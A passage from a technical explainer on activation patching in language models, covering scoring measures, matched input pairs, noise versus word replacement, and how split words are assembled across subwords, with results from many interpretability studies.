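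Probability is a less consistent measure because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability can fail to detect components that work against the right answer.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output and not just two words. For an output distribution P, its divergence from the source's distribution is

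D(P_source ‖ P) = Σᵥ P_source(v) · log( P_source(v) / P(v) )

where the sum runs over all entries v in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Zhang and Nanda measure a patch by how much it reduces this divergence. A patch that raises "are" but also makes an unrelated word likely would do well on logit difference and poorly on KL divergence. The drawback is that KL divergence also registers changes that have nothing to do with number. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, and they trust logit difference most where the measures disagree.

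### An example with "so" and "yet"

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, used patching to find where models process the difference between a consequence and a contrast. They gave sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ____ to run this morning" to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, each with 32 layers, and asked for "able" or "unable". Changing "yet" to "so" changes the right answer from "unable" to "able". Without examples in the prompt, Llama scored 0.96 and Mistral 0.80 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

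The researchers patched either at "so" or "yet" or at the last position of the prompt, using only sentences that the model had completed correctly. Patches at the conjunction changed the answer in the early to middle layers and then lost their effect. Patches at the last position did little in the lower layers and flipped the answer at around layer 15. The influence on the answer thus moves from the conjunction to the end of the prompt, much as in Yan's additions.

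Patching the embedding at the conjunction amounts to replacing "yet" with "so", which must change the answer even if the state there encodes only the word's identity. Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the early and middle layers at the conjunction encode whether the relation is causal or contrasting, but the result doesn't support this for the earliest layers. The more informative findings are how many layers the effect lasts for at the conjunction and at which layer it appears at the end.

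They avoid this problem in another comparison, which pairs sentences with and without "not" in the first clause, as in "She did not break rules, yet she was ____ to join the team". Both runs have "yet" at the patched position, so patching its embedding does nothing. Any effect from patching a higher layer must come from what attention has brought to "yet" from the first clause. They report similar patterns for these pairs.

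They also write that in the higher layers, swapping activations can no longer reverse the output. This may be true of the output of a single attention block, which is only one term in the running sum, but it cannot be true of the whole state at the last position, because copying that state after the last layer always produces the source's answer.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A patch from "men" into "man" tests whether the state at the noun is sufficient to make the model prefer "are" when everything else comes from the singular sentence. To test whether the state is necessary, the experimenter patches from "man" into "men" and checks whether the model stops preferring "are". Heimersheim and Nanda call a patch meant to restore a behaviour denoising, and a patch meant to break it noising.

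Copying in the two directions can give different results. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both carry grammatical number to the end of the sentence, and the model outputs "are" if either of them signals a plural. Copying A's output from the plural run into the singular run is then sufficient for "are". Copying A's output from the singular run into the plural run changes nothing, because B still signals a plural, so A looks unimportant. If the model outputs "are" only when both heads signal a plural, neither head is sufficient alone, and both are necessary.

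*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a component that is sufficient but not necessary for a copying task. When the experimenters gave the second layer's attention the keys and values from the clean run, the model recovered its full accuracy. The task didn't normally require that attention block, because the first layer's attention had already written the answer into the residual stream.

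The sentences with "man" and "men" are both uncorrupted, so one patch can test two claims. If copying the state at "men" into the sentence with "man" changes the verb from "is" to "are", the plural state was sufficient for "are" and the singular state was necessary for "is". The reverse patch is still worth running. Curth and colleagues found in their fine-tuned models that copying the state at "uncle" into a story with "brother" worked much better than the reverse. Later words attended more to "uncle" and, before the patch, had already taken up information about it that the patch could not remove.

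More than one state in the model can be sufficient for the same output. The embedding of "men", the state at "men" two layers up and the state at "park" near the end may each be sufficient for "are", since they are stages of the same route. Their recoveries can therefore all be close to 1 and should not be added up. Success at layer 4 also doesn't show that layer 4 itself contributed, because the copied state contains everything the earlier layers of the source run had computed at that position.

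Both kinds of test concern only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can locate the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but it will miss the parts that recognise a political leader or predict a country as the answer, because those parts do the same thing in both runs. Similarly, a patch from "men" to "man" will miss whatever makes the model predict a verb after "park".

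### Ablation, steering and holding

Ablation replaces a state or a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs. Like deleting a probe's directions, it can do general damage. Ablating the state at "man" could change the verb only because it removes the information that there is a noun. Patching in the state at "men" keeps a noun there and changes little besides its number, if the two sentences match well.

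In steering, the experimenter adds a vector v to the state, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Yan used a version of this to change single digits in Llama's sums, such as turning 423 into 453. Yan subtracted a direction for the old digit and added one for the new, choosing the two strengths by trying several values on a small set of examples. Too large a strength can push the state beyond anything the model would compute for a real text. Gao and Gao limit this risk by measuring how far apart the states from two matched prompts are along the direction, then steering by that amount. A patch is the special case in which v is the source's state minus the target's and α is 1, so there is no strength to choose.

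None of these methods alone shows how a change at one word reaches the answer. To find out, researchers patch an earlier component while holding a later one at its unpatched value, and see how much of the effect disappears. Gandikota and colleagues did this with the letters and shapes. Copying the outputs of 16 attention heads at the word for the shape, such as "star", made Qwen3-VL look in the source's panel in 85.9% of cases. They then kept this patch but fed 16 other heads, at the colon, the unpatched values. The model returned to its original answer in 99.8% of cases, so nearly all of the patch's effect had passed through the heads at the colon.

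## Choosing matched source and target inputs

A patch replaces the whole state, so it carries over every difference between the source and the target at that site. The choice of pair therefore determines what the experiment tests. For this reason, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives every test item fixed partner inputs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of partner for multiple-choice questions. Swapping the correct option's symbol tests how the model ties its answer to a label, while swapping its content tests how the model picks the answer.

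Zhang and Nanda found that this choice affects which attention heads patching identifies. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Mary". GPT-2 Small has three attention heads that copy the right name to the end. When they made the partner sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary", patching heads one at a time missed most of the three. When they instead changed the two names at their first mention, almost every version of the method found all three. The first change alters which name is repeated and the second alters the names themselves, so the patches traced different information.

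### What a pair has to satisfy

To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, a pair should meet the four requirements in this table.

| Requirement | A pair that breaks it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tested variable differs | "The benches in the park" and "The man in the park", for a probe that detects living things | The patch changes "is" to "are" because of number |
| The subwords line up | "The alpacas in the park" (seven subwords) and "The man in the park" (five) | The fifth state comes from "in" and lands on "park" |
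| The unpatched model gives different and correct answers | "The men in the park" and "The man in the park", in a model that continues both with "is" | Even a perfect transfer leaves the answer at "is" |
| The probe classifies both inputs correctly | "Men" and "man", with a probe that labels both singular | A change to "are" must come from something the probe misses |

Few pairs of real words differ in only one variable. *PatchLens* describes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as minimally different, but the two landmarks differ in city, country, age and shape. If a patch changes the output from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied state was enough to produce "Paris". That state may have contained the city, or only the landmark's identity, which later layers used to look up the city.

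A pair can differ in several inputs if the hypothesis predicts an answer that neither run would give. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses sums of three numbers. Suppose the target is 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 and the source is 3 + 9 + 7 = 19. If the patched state holds the sum of the source's first two numbers, the model should answer 12 + 8 = 20 (a figure in the paper misprints 3 + 9 as 11). An answer of 20 would rule out that the patch had simply copied the source's final answer, but it would not show whether the state holds the sum 12 or the numbers 3 and 9 separately.

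Requiring the subwords to line up also reduces the number of usable pairs. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether a request was safe given an image. With a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, for example, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. They wrote 57 such pairs, each differing in one word. The models judged both requests correctly in 43, 39 and 28 pairs respectively. Of these, 37, 33 and 24 had inputs of equal length that differed at exactly one position. When equal length is impossible, a shared stretch of text can help. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), the prompts differ in length but the same fixed response follows both, so the researchers count positions from the start of the response. If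 the differing words have unequal numbers of subwords, researchers must also choose which subword to patch.

If the model answers either the source or the target input wrongly, the score is hard to interpret. A target that already gives "are" would count as a flip without any patch, and a source that gives "is" would make a faithful transfer look like a failure. GPT-2 XL averaged only 49.0% accuracy on the 145 pairs of factual prompts that Zhang and Nanda used, so for about half of the prompts they measured the recovery of an answer that the model would not normally give.

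A patch can work better in one direction than the other even when the model answers both the source and target questions correctly. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes multiple-choice experiments that replaced only a learned part of the model's state, meant to hold the position of the right option. Patching from a question with digits as option labels into one with the original labels moved the answer to the source's position in 92.4 to 95.8% of pairs. Patching in the other direction did so in only 45.3 to 49.3% of pairs, even though the model answered 95.0% of the digit-labelled questions correctly. Using the same format for the source and target is safer.

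A patch can succeed even when the requirement on the probe is not met, so the requirement is easy to forget. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a trigger of three Latin words that makes it continue English text in French. After the trigger, a probe trained to tell French from English classified the state at the last position as English for most of the middle and later layers, yet corrupting that state at any layer removed the French output. If an experimenter had tested this probe using triggered prompts as sources, the patch would have produced French, and the experimenter would have credited the probe's representation with an effect that came from something else in the state.

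The failure may be partly due to the probe, which was trained on only 30 pairs of sentences. But the probe recognised ordinary French text at every layer, so its accuracy on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem. Detecting it requires running the probe on the source and target inputs themselves.

### Replacing a word or adding noise

An experimenter can also damage the original sentence instead of finding a second one to match it. In a version of patching that became common in 2022, researchers added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then tried to restore the answer by copying in states from the undamaged run. Adding noise always preserves the input's length, but the damaged input has no alternative answer such as "Rome" and is unlike anything in the model's training data.

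Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches, noise and replacement, in 2023. In GPT-2 XL, patching the MLPs at the subject of a factual prompt gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise. This peak was two to five times as high as the peak with a replaced subject. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper result.

Zhang and Nanda's experiments with the names suggest why the two methods disagree. On unaltered sentences, the heads that copy the answer put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a replacement, they showed the same pattern with the two names exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21, so the noise had disrupted how the heads work as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of some earlier heads that influence which name these heads attend to. This recovered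 the full logit difference after replacement (1.04) but less than half of it after noise (0.49). They recommend replacement whenever a suitable partner exists.

In 2026, Kulumba and colleagues still used noise for their main experiments, then found that the noised prompts made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments and similar garbage in 6 of 10 test cases. They repeated some measurements with common English words, such as "the" and "of", in place of the trigger. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, however, copying the state at the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with the common words. Their explanation is that attention heads in layers 4 to 7 still had to read the trigger's positions, where noise left nothing usable.

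They also write that noise inflates recovery in early layers, but in their result at layer 3, noise lowers it. Underestimating recovery is the more worrying error when testing whether a state is used, because a recovery of 1% looks like a clear negative.

When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues added noise to the image positions of unsafe inputs, the verdict changed to "safe" for only 28 of the 66 image pairs that their models had judged correctly. Unrealistic states can also produce false positives. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives constructed examples in which such a state activates a normally unused pathway and the output still agrees with the experimenter's hypothesis.

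### Changing one input at a time

Some variables cannot change alone, because the model would have to compute them from several inputs. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task of this kind, in which a small transformer has to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt contains a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from zero at the right. The answer is

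⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient N/B^D is 255/16, or about 15.94. It rounds down to 15, and the remainder of 15 after division by 16 is 15. An obvious hypothesis is that the model follows the formula: it computes B^D, then N/B^D, then rounds and takes the remainder.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer models from different random starts. The models averaged 99.83% correct on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data. Each digit of the prompt is its own subword in a fixed position, so any two prompts line up position by position.

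Linear probes supported the hypothesis. At the position of the D digit, a probe for N/B^D reached an R² of 0.96, where R² is the share of variation in the true values that the predictions explain. The same kind of regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.50, so the quotient was much easier to read from the network than from the inputs. Training was not the main reason, since probes on the same networks before training also did well, and training closed at most about a third of the remaining gap to a perfect score at any layer.

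The researchers then tested whether the model uses the quotient at this position. They call the target run, which receives the patch, the "source", and they call the source run the "donor". For each held-out target that a model answered correctly, they chose three sources. One differed from the target only in N, one only in B and one only in D, and each had a different answer from the target.

In every layer, the patch replaced the key and value vectors that the positions producing the answer read from the D digit. It left the residual-stream state at the D digit unchanged, so it affected only one route, from the D digit to the output.

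| Source differs from target only in | Target's answer (%) | Source's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.00 | 99.84 |

Changing any of the three inputs changes the quotient. The target above has N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1. A source with the same B and D but N = 100 has a quotient of 6.25 and an answer of 6. If the output positions read the quotient from the D digit, the patch should have changed the target's answer from 15 to 6, or at least disturbed it. The patch changed no answers across all such pairs. The output positions evidently read information from the D digit that depends on D and not on N or B.

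D and the quotient N/B^D change together in the pairs whose sources differ in D. If the experiment had used only those pairs, the near-perfect transfer would have looked like proof that the model uses the quotient, which is the wrong conclusion.

That transfer was also predictable, for the same reason as Gao and Gao's swapped labels. The two prompts differ only at the D digit, and the patch replaced the keys and values read from that digit in every layer. As expected, the 99.84% figure is almost exactly the models' ordinary accuracy. The evidence against the quotient comes from the zeros for N and B, because the architecture did not require them.

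Patching layer 1 alone tested where the information about D passes. It produced the source's answer in 67.63% of pairs, with a range of 42.72% to 81.13% across the three models, and the target's answer in 25.11%. Blocking attention from the output positions to the D digit gave similar results. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% with layers 4 to 9 blocked but fell to 35.06% with layers 1 to 9 blocked. The probes could still read the quotient in the later layers, but accuracy hardly depended on attention to the D digit there.

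Although Darade and Thorat tested only one route, their negative result covers everything the D digit's position could contribute to the answer. The D digit is the last item before the output marker, so the only later positions that could pass on its contents are the ones whose reading they changed. The result doesn't cover the output positions themselves. N, B and D seem to reach those positions mostly by separate routes, and the models may well compute a quotient there. Darade and Thorat leave open whether they do.

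### The same word in two contexts

Early patches between "so" and "yet" did little more than swap the two words. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) acknowledges the same problem. Its prompts give a familiar word a new meaning and later ask about it, while the matched prompts use a weakly meaningful word instead. In all five models, the most effective two-position patch was at the two places where the words differ. The paper notes that in early layers this nearly replaces the input itself.

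Ambiguous words can avoid this problem, as did Bhattacharyya and Wein's sentence pairs in which both sentences contain "yet". "Bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, so any effect of a patch must come from the context. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tried this on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, using words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and words that have gained a newer meaning, such as "mouse".

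Scott and colleagues copied the state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other and compared the ten most likely next words with those of the source run. For words with unrelated meanings, the average overlap was 0.23 to 0.34 after patches in early layers, 0.66 to 0.79 in middle layers and 0.95 to 0.97 in late layers. The two states were less similar in direction in the middle layers than in the late ones. They conclude that late-layer states determine the output even though the states for the two meanings are more alike there.

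Much of the late-layer effect follows from where they measured it. They do not say at which position they read the prediction, but it must be the patched one, since a late patch could hardly affect predictions at later positions. Patching that position after the last layer always reproduces the source's prediction. With a patch a few layers earlier, attention can still bring in some of the target's context, but it has little opportunity to change the result. The late group covers layers 9 to 11 of 12 in GPT-2 and 49 to 63 of 64 in Qwen (counting from zero), so the result is guaranteed only at the group's final layer. Still, an overlap of 0.95 would be unsurprising for any word, ambiguous or not.

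We also learn little from the early layers. The researchers admitted pairs whose unpatched predictions already overlapped by up to 0.4, so an overlap of 0.3 after patching may mean that the patch had no effect. The middle layers are the most informative, because the state at the word already contains enough of the source's context to reproduce most of the source's predictions, while much of the network has yet to run.

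It is less certain that this context concerns the word's meaning. In the text, Scott and colleagues illustrate their pairs with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These sentences differ only after "bank", so the causal mask makes their states at that word identical in every layer, and a patch there could not change anything. The sentences they list for the experiment avoid this mistake by varying the words before the ambiguous one. But many also vary that word's part of speech, as in "She broke her arm" and "They decided to arm the guards". The model predicts different words after a noun than after a verb, whatever the noun means.

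The selection of pairs made this worse. Scott and colleagues kept a pair only if the model's predictions after the word differed strongly (a KL divergence above 1). "Arm" passed in all three models. The pair "The brown bat" (the animal) and "The wooden bat" (the club) passed in none, presumably because a similar verb can follow either. The experiment's requirements left 66 to 86 of the 190 candidate pairs with unrelated meanings, depending on the model, and 25 to 36 of the 97 pairs with a newer meaning. A cleaner test would use two meanings with the same part of speech, put the distinguishing context before the word, and measure a later word whose choice depends on the meaning.

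### The cost of keeping only solved pairs

Requiring correct answers makes a patch easier to interpret, but it restricts the conclusion to inputs that the model answers correctly, which can be a minority. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues made pairs that differ in a word and another 60 that differ in a small region of the image, such as a traffic light that turns red. Their three models judged 28, 15 and 23 of the 60 image pairs correctly, so the patching results for the second model cover only a quarter of them.

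Such a filter may remove the pairs where the model has the information but doesn't use it. In 78 cases, one of the three models judged an unsafe image to be safe. In 61 of those cases, the same model correctly answered a direct question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues examined where the hazard was lost in 59 of these cases. At the changed region of the image, the states differed between the safe and unsafe versions as much as they did in solved pairs. At the text after the image, the difference was only 9 to 20% of its usual size, compared with 75 to 85% when the question was about what the image showed. In solved pairs, patching traces a path from the image to the text after it and then to the last position. An experimenter who looked only at those pairs would conclude that the model uses its representation of the hazard, and would not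 learn how often the path fails at the text.

The filter also complicates comparisons between models. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines how hints such as "I think the answer is X" sway models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It normally uses only questions that a model answers correctly without the hint, and compares two models on questions that both answer correctly. This is fair to both models, but it limits the comparison mainly to questions that the weaker one finds easy.

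A patching test needs source and target inputs with different answers, but the model doesn't have to answer them correctly. An experimenter can score a patch by whether it produces the answer the model gave on the source input, right or wrong, and report solved and unsolved pairs separately. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* gives one indication of how including wrong answers affects results. Its method, which learns which part of the state to replace, normally trains only on questions that the model answers correctly. Training without this filter, and with the model's own output distribution in place of the right answers, lowered the share of successful interventions on a small Gemma model from 90.24% to 89.34%.

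## Which subword carries the word

A word that is a single subword can be patched at only one position, but "upholds", which Pythia's tokenizer splits into "up" and "holds", can be patched at two. Researchers usually patch the last subword of a split word, because the causal mask stops earlier subwords from attending to later ones.

The causal mask determines only where the whole word can be represented. Attention still has to move information from "up" to "holds", which takes at least one layer and often several, so patching the last subword at an early layer may copy little more than that fragment. Some words are also predictable before their last subword. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) points out that a model that has read "The", "E" and "iff" may already have identified the Eiffel Tower before it reads "el" and "Tower".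 In such cases an earlier subword can carry much of what a probe would find at the last one.

### Token erasure and the inner lexicon

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B's hidden states to identify the subword at the same position or a nearby one. At the last subword of a split word such as "northeastern" ("n", "ort", "he", "astern"), the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers, both for that subword and for the ones before it. Other positions did not show this drop. Feucht and colleagues call it token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the fragments with a representation of the word. However, the probes were trained on all kinds of positions together, so they may have missed fragments that the model stores in a different form once a word is complete.

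Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether the last subword represents the word. They gave Llama-2-7B real words of two to four subwords, and nonwords made by shuffling the same subwords while keeping typical endings at the end. A classifier that labelled each state by its four nearest neighbours told words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy at the last subword, but only 61% at the second-to-last subword of longer words, where guessing would give 50%.

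They then moved the state at the last subword into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, putting the state in that word's place. When the state came from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out every subword of the original word in 64% of cases. Kaplan and colleagues call the words a model can recover this way its inner lexicon. For 22.6% of the split words, the model didn't reproduce the word from any layer's state. The model may not treat those words as units, or the new prompt may have failed to bring them out. Either way, an experimenter can't assume that the last subword of every split word holds the whole word.

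One of their experiments also tested whether the model uses the representation. They split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital, which it gave correctly in 88% of cases (95% with the names intact). In about 5% of layers, the MLP's output at the last subword resembled the embedding of the country's full name. Deleting those outputs lowered accuracy to 41%, while deleting the same number of random MLP outputs lowered it to 74%. The model evidently used the reassembled name to find the capital.

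### Words split on purpose

Busigin and Pinter examined how this reassembly, or detokenization, works in Llama 2-7B. They needed a standard for a correctly assembled word, so they used only words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them artificially. A pool of 8,933 words met this condition. For each one they compared the state at the last subword of the split version, h_split, with the state at the intact word, h_whole, near the end of the network (layer 30 of 32, counting from zero). Their measure is the cosine similarity of the two,

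c = (h_split · h_whole) / (|h_split| |h_whole|)

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. They call it canonicity. It tracks behaviour fairly well. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next subword was the same as after the intact word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

How well the model recovers a split word depends heavily on where the split falls. After "ad" and "vanced", the model continued much as it would after "advanced", with words like "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, after "media" and "n", it predicted "ation". Patching at the last subword of such a word would transfer a different word from the one the experimenter intended.

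Busigin and Pinter paired a successful split (the source) with a failed one (the target). Some pairs shared the last subword, such as "po" + "or" (similarity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). Others shared the first, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). After each patch, they measured how close the target's final state had come to the state of the source's intact word, which they report as recovery.

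They patched only the output of a single attention or MLP block at the last subword. The table gives the results for layer 1, which is the second layer because they number layers from zero.

| Output patched at the last subword | Pairs that share the last subword | Pairs that share the first subword |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| MLP, layer 1 | Below 28% | 53% |

When "or" is the same in both words, the difference between "poor" and "error" can reach it only through attention. A single attention block in the second layer transmits about half of that difference, mostly through three of its heads. When the words share "fo", attention brings nearly the same signal from "fo" to both, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between the two outputs. The 1% is therefore expected, because the patch had almost nothing to transfer. The result does rule out the possibility that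 attention sends a general signal that the word has been assembled successfully, because the outcomes in these pairs differ although the attention outputs barely do. The MLP produces the different outcomes by combining the attention output with the subword already at the position.

Pairs that share the first subword have inputs that differ only at the last position, so copying the whole state there would reproduce the source's result at every layer. To be informative, the test had to patch a single block's output instead. In pairs that share the last subword, both runs start from the same embedding at that position, so copying the whole state is also informative. Doing so after layer 1 closed about 60% of the gap, and doing so after layer 2 closed more than 80%.

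Cosine similarity could rise without changing what the model predicts, so Busigin and Pinter repeated both main patches and scored the model's prediction of the next subword. The attention patch raised the share of targets whose top prediction matched the one after the source's intact word from 3.5% to 27.6%. The share for successful splits was 60.4%, so the patch closed 42% of the gap. A patch at the same site from an unrelated word closed 1%. The MLP patch closed 40%, and its unrelated-word control closed 2%. On cosine similarity, the unrelated words closed 8% of the gap with the attention patch and 12% with the MLP patch, so part of any recovery on that measure does not depend on the particular word.

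Early attention also passes information between separate words. To see how much of the effect was specific to split words, Busigin and Pinter applied the attention patch to 1,000 two-word sequences paired like "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

### Longer words and other models

The more subwords a word has, the more layers it takes for the last subword to carry the word. Busigin and Pinter extended the experiment to words of up to six subwords that differed only in the first, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". Copying the state at the last subword closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words of two subwords, by layer 5 for three and by layer 6 for six. The distance between the differing subword and the last one also matters. When three-subword words differed in the middle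 subword instead of the first, copying closed 80% of the gap by layer 3.

The middle subwords carry some of the information from the first subword to the last. When the experimenters replaced the states at the middle positions of a successful split with those from its failed partner, the similarity at the last subword fell by up to 9% for words of three subwords and up to 21% for words of five. Those positions held the same subwords in both runs, so the loss must come from information they had received from the first subword. Each position passed this information on within two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. Most of the signal seems to reach the last subword without going through the middle ones, but for a few layers it is spread over several positions.

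The number of layers also varies with how a model represents the order of the text. GPT-2 and OPT use learned absolute encodings, which add a learned vector for each position to the embedding. Llama and Pythia use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between two subwords. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers the attention score in proportion to distance. For seven of the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the table shows the first layer, counting from zero, at which a patch at the last subword closed at least 80% of the gap.

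| Model | Positional encoding | Layers in model | Two subwords | Three subwords | Four subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | Rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

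All six rotary models finished two-subword words by layer 3, and none of the five with learned absolute encodings did so before layer 5. Size, tokenizer and training data did not divide the models this way. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head with access to relative distance can find the preceding subword in one step, while a model with absolute encodings first has to compute which position comes just before.

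These figures matter most for small models. Busigin and Pinter did not include Pythia-70M, but if it needs as many layers as Pythia-410M, the whole word "upholds" would become available only in the fourth of its six layers. That would leave very few layers before the point where nothing later can read it.

### Words that the tokenizer really splits

Comparing a split word with its intact form works only for words that have an intact form, which excludes most rare words, technical terms and names. These are the words for which an experimenter has to choose a subword. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same mechanism handles them.

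Drug names offer some evidence. Their endings follow an official system, so "-cillin" marks a penicillin-type antibiotic. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented names with a real ending, such as "dimicillin", and names without one, such as "dimiglimto". They asked models to choose the right definition from four options, one of which was that the drug doesn't exist. Then they copied single states from the prompt with the real ending into the prompt without it and measured how much the probability of the matching definition rose.

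In Meditron3-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest rise from a patch at the last subword was 0.176, at layer 4. The largest rise was 0.086 at the second-to-last subword, 0.023 at the middle subwords and 0.004 at the first. The small rise at the first subword isn't evidence that models make little use of it. "Dimicillin" and "dimiglimto" both begin with "dimi", so when the tokenizer gives them the same first subword, the states there are identical and copying one can't change anything. The second-to-last subword is also often part of the ending.

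For drugs that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct recognised only by their full names, a patch from the real drug had a larger effect than a patch from an invented drug with the same ending. If the ending is split into the same subwords in both names, this difference must come from the beginning of the name. The state at the last subword therefore seems to combine the parts of naturally split words too. For drugs that the model classified by their ending alone, the two patches had nearly the same effect.

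Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, splitting the words in four sets of multiple-choice questions into single letters. Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36. Blocking attention between a word's letters in the first five layers made the original word harder to read from the states. Blocking it from an early layer onward reduced accuracy.

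Yang and colleagues also deleted each word's direction from the states at all of its letters, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. This did a lot of damage when it started in the early layers and little when it started late. They infer that the model needs the recovered words early and no longer needs them later. But starting earlier also deletes the direction at more layers, which could account for some of the difference. And because the deletion covered every letter, it doesn't show which position the model read.

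### The first, the last or all subwords

Which patches can work depends on where the two words differ. The table covers words of two subwords in otherwise identical sentences.

| The words differ in | Patch at the first subword | Patch at the last subword |
|---|---|---|
| The first subword ("po" + "or", "err" + "or") | Full effect at the embedding, fading as attention carries the difference onward | No effect at the embedding, growing as the model assembles the word |
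| The last subword ("fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od") | No effect at any layer | Full effect at the embedding, fading as later words take up the difference |

"Alpaca" and "alpacas" belong in the bottom row if both begin with "al" and "p". When the text before them is also the same, copying the states at "al" or "p" is equivalent to a self-patch. Any change in the verb would point to a fault in the code. No change would not show whether the model uses those subwords, because the patch replaces each state with an identical one.

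For words that differ near the beginning, the main danger is a false negative from patching the last subword at too early a layer. In GPT-2 XL, patching the last subword closed 2.3% of the gap at layer 1 but more than 80% by layer 7. A researcher who tested only the first few layers might have concluded that the model does not use the word. The patched state also still attends to the target's earlier subwords in the layers above, which mixes the two words. In Llama-2-7B, this matters less after the first few layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that attention from the last subword of a two-subword word to the first falls by up to about 90% after layers 2 and 3.

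Patching the last subword is therefore the better test once detokenization is complete. To find the layer where this happens in a particular model, one can take pairs that share their last subword, patch the whole state there layer by layer, and see where the effect levels off. Busigin and Pinter's figures for different models are only a rough guide, because they come from isolated words that have a single-subword form.

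Before that point, the patch has to cover all the word's subwords, including the middle ones, which may already hold information from the first. In layers where the first subword has passed on its information but the last has not yet received all of it, patching any single position may not be enough. Patching all the subwords at the embedding is the same as replacing the word, so an effect there only confirms that the model distinguishes the two words. Patching them all in a middle layer is more informative, and comparing the result with a patch of the last subword alone shows how much the following words still depend on the other subwords. This comparison matters even more if the probe pools several subwords.

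The last subword also stops being a useful site once the model has moved the word's information to later positions. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) measured this in Llama 2-7B with translation prompts. For example, the source prompt might be to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the states at the last subword of the source word to the last subword of the target word, and the model tended to output the Chinese word for "book". This worked if the patch began anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. Together with the figures for detokenization, this suggests a usable range of roughly layers 5 to 15 in this model for words of three or four subwords.

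Dumas and colleagues replaced the state at the starting layer and at every layer above it, so even patches starting at layer 0 supplied the fully assembled word from higher layers. The success of these patches therefore doesn't show that the word was complete at layer 0. Replacing the state at only one layer probably wouldn't work so early.

### Words with unequal numbers of subwords

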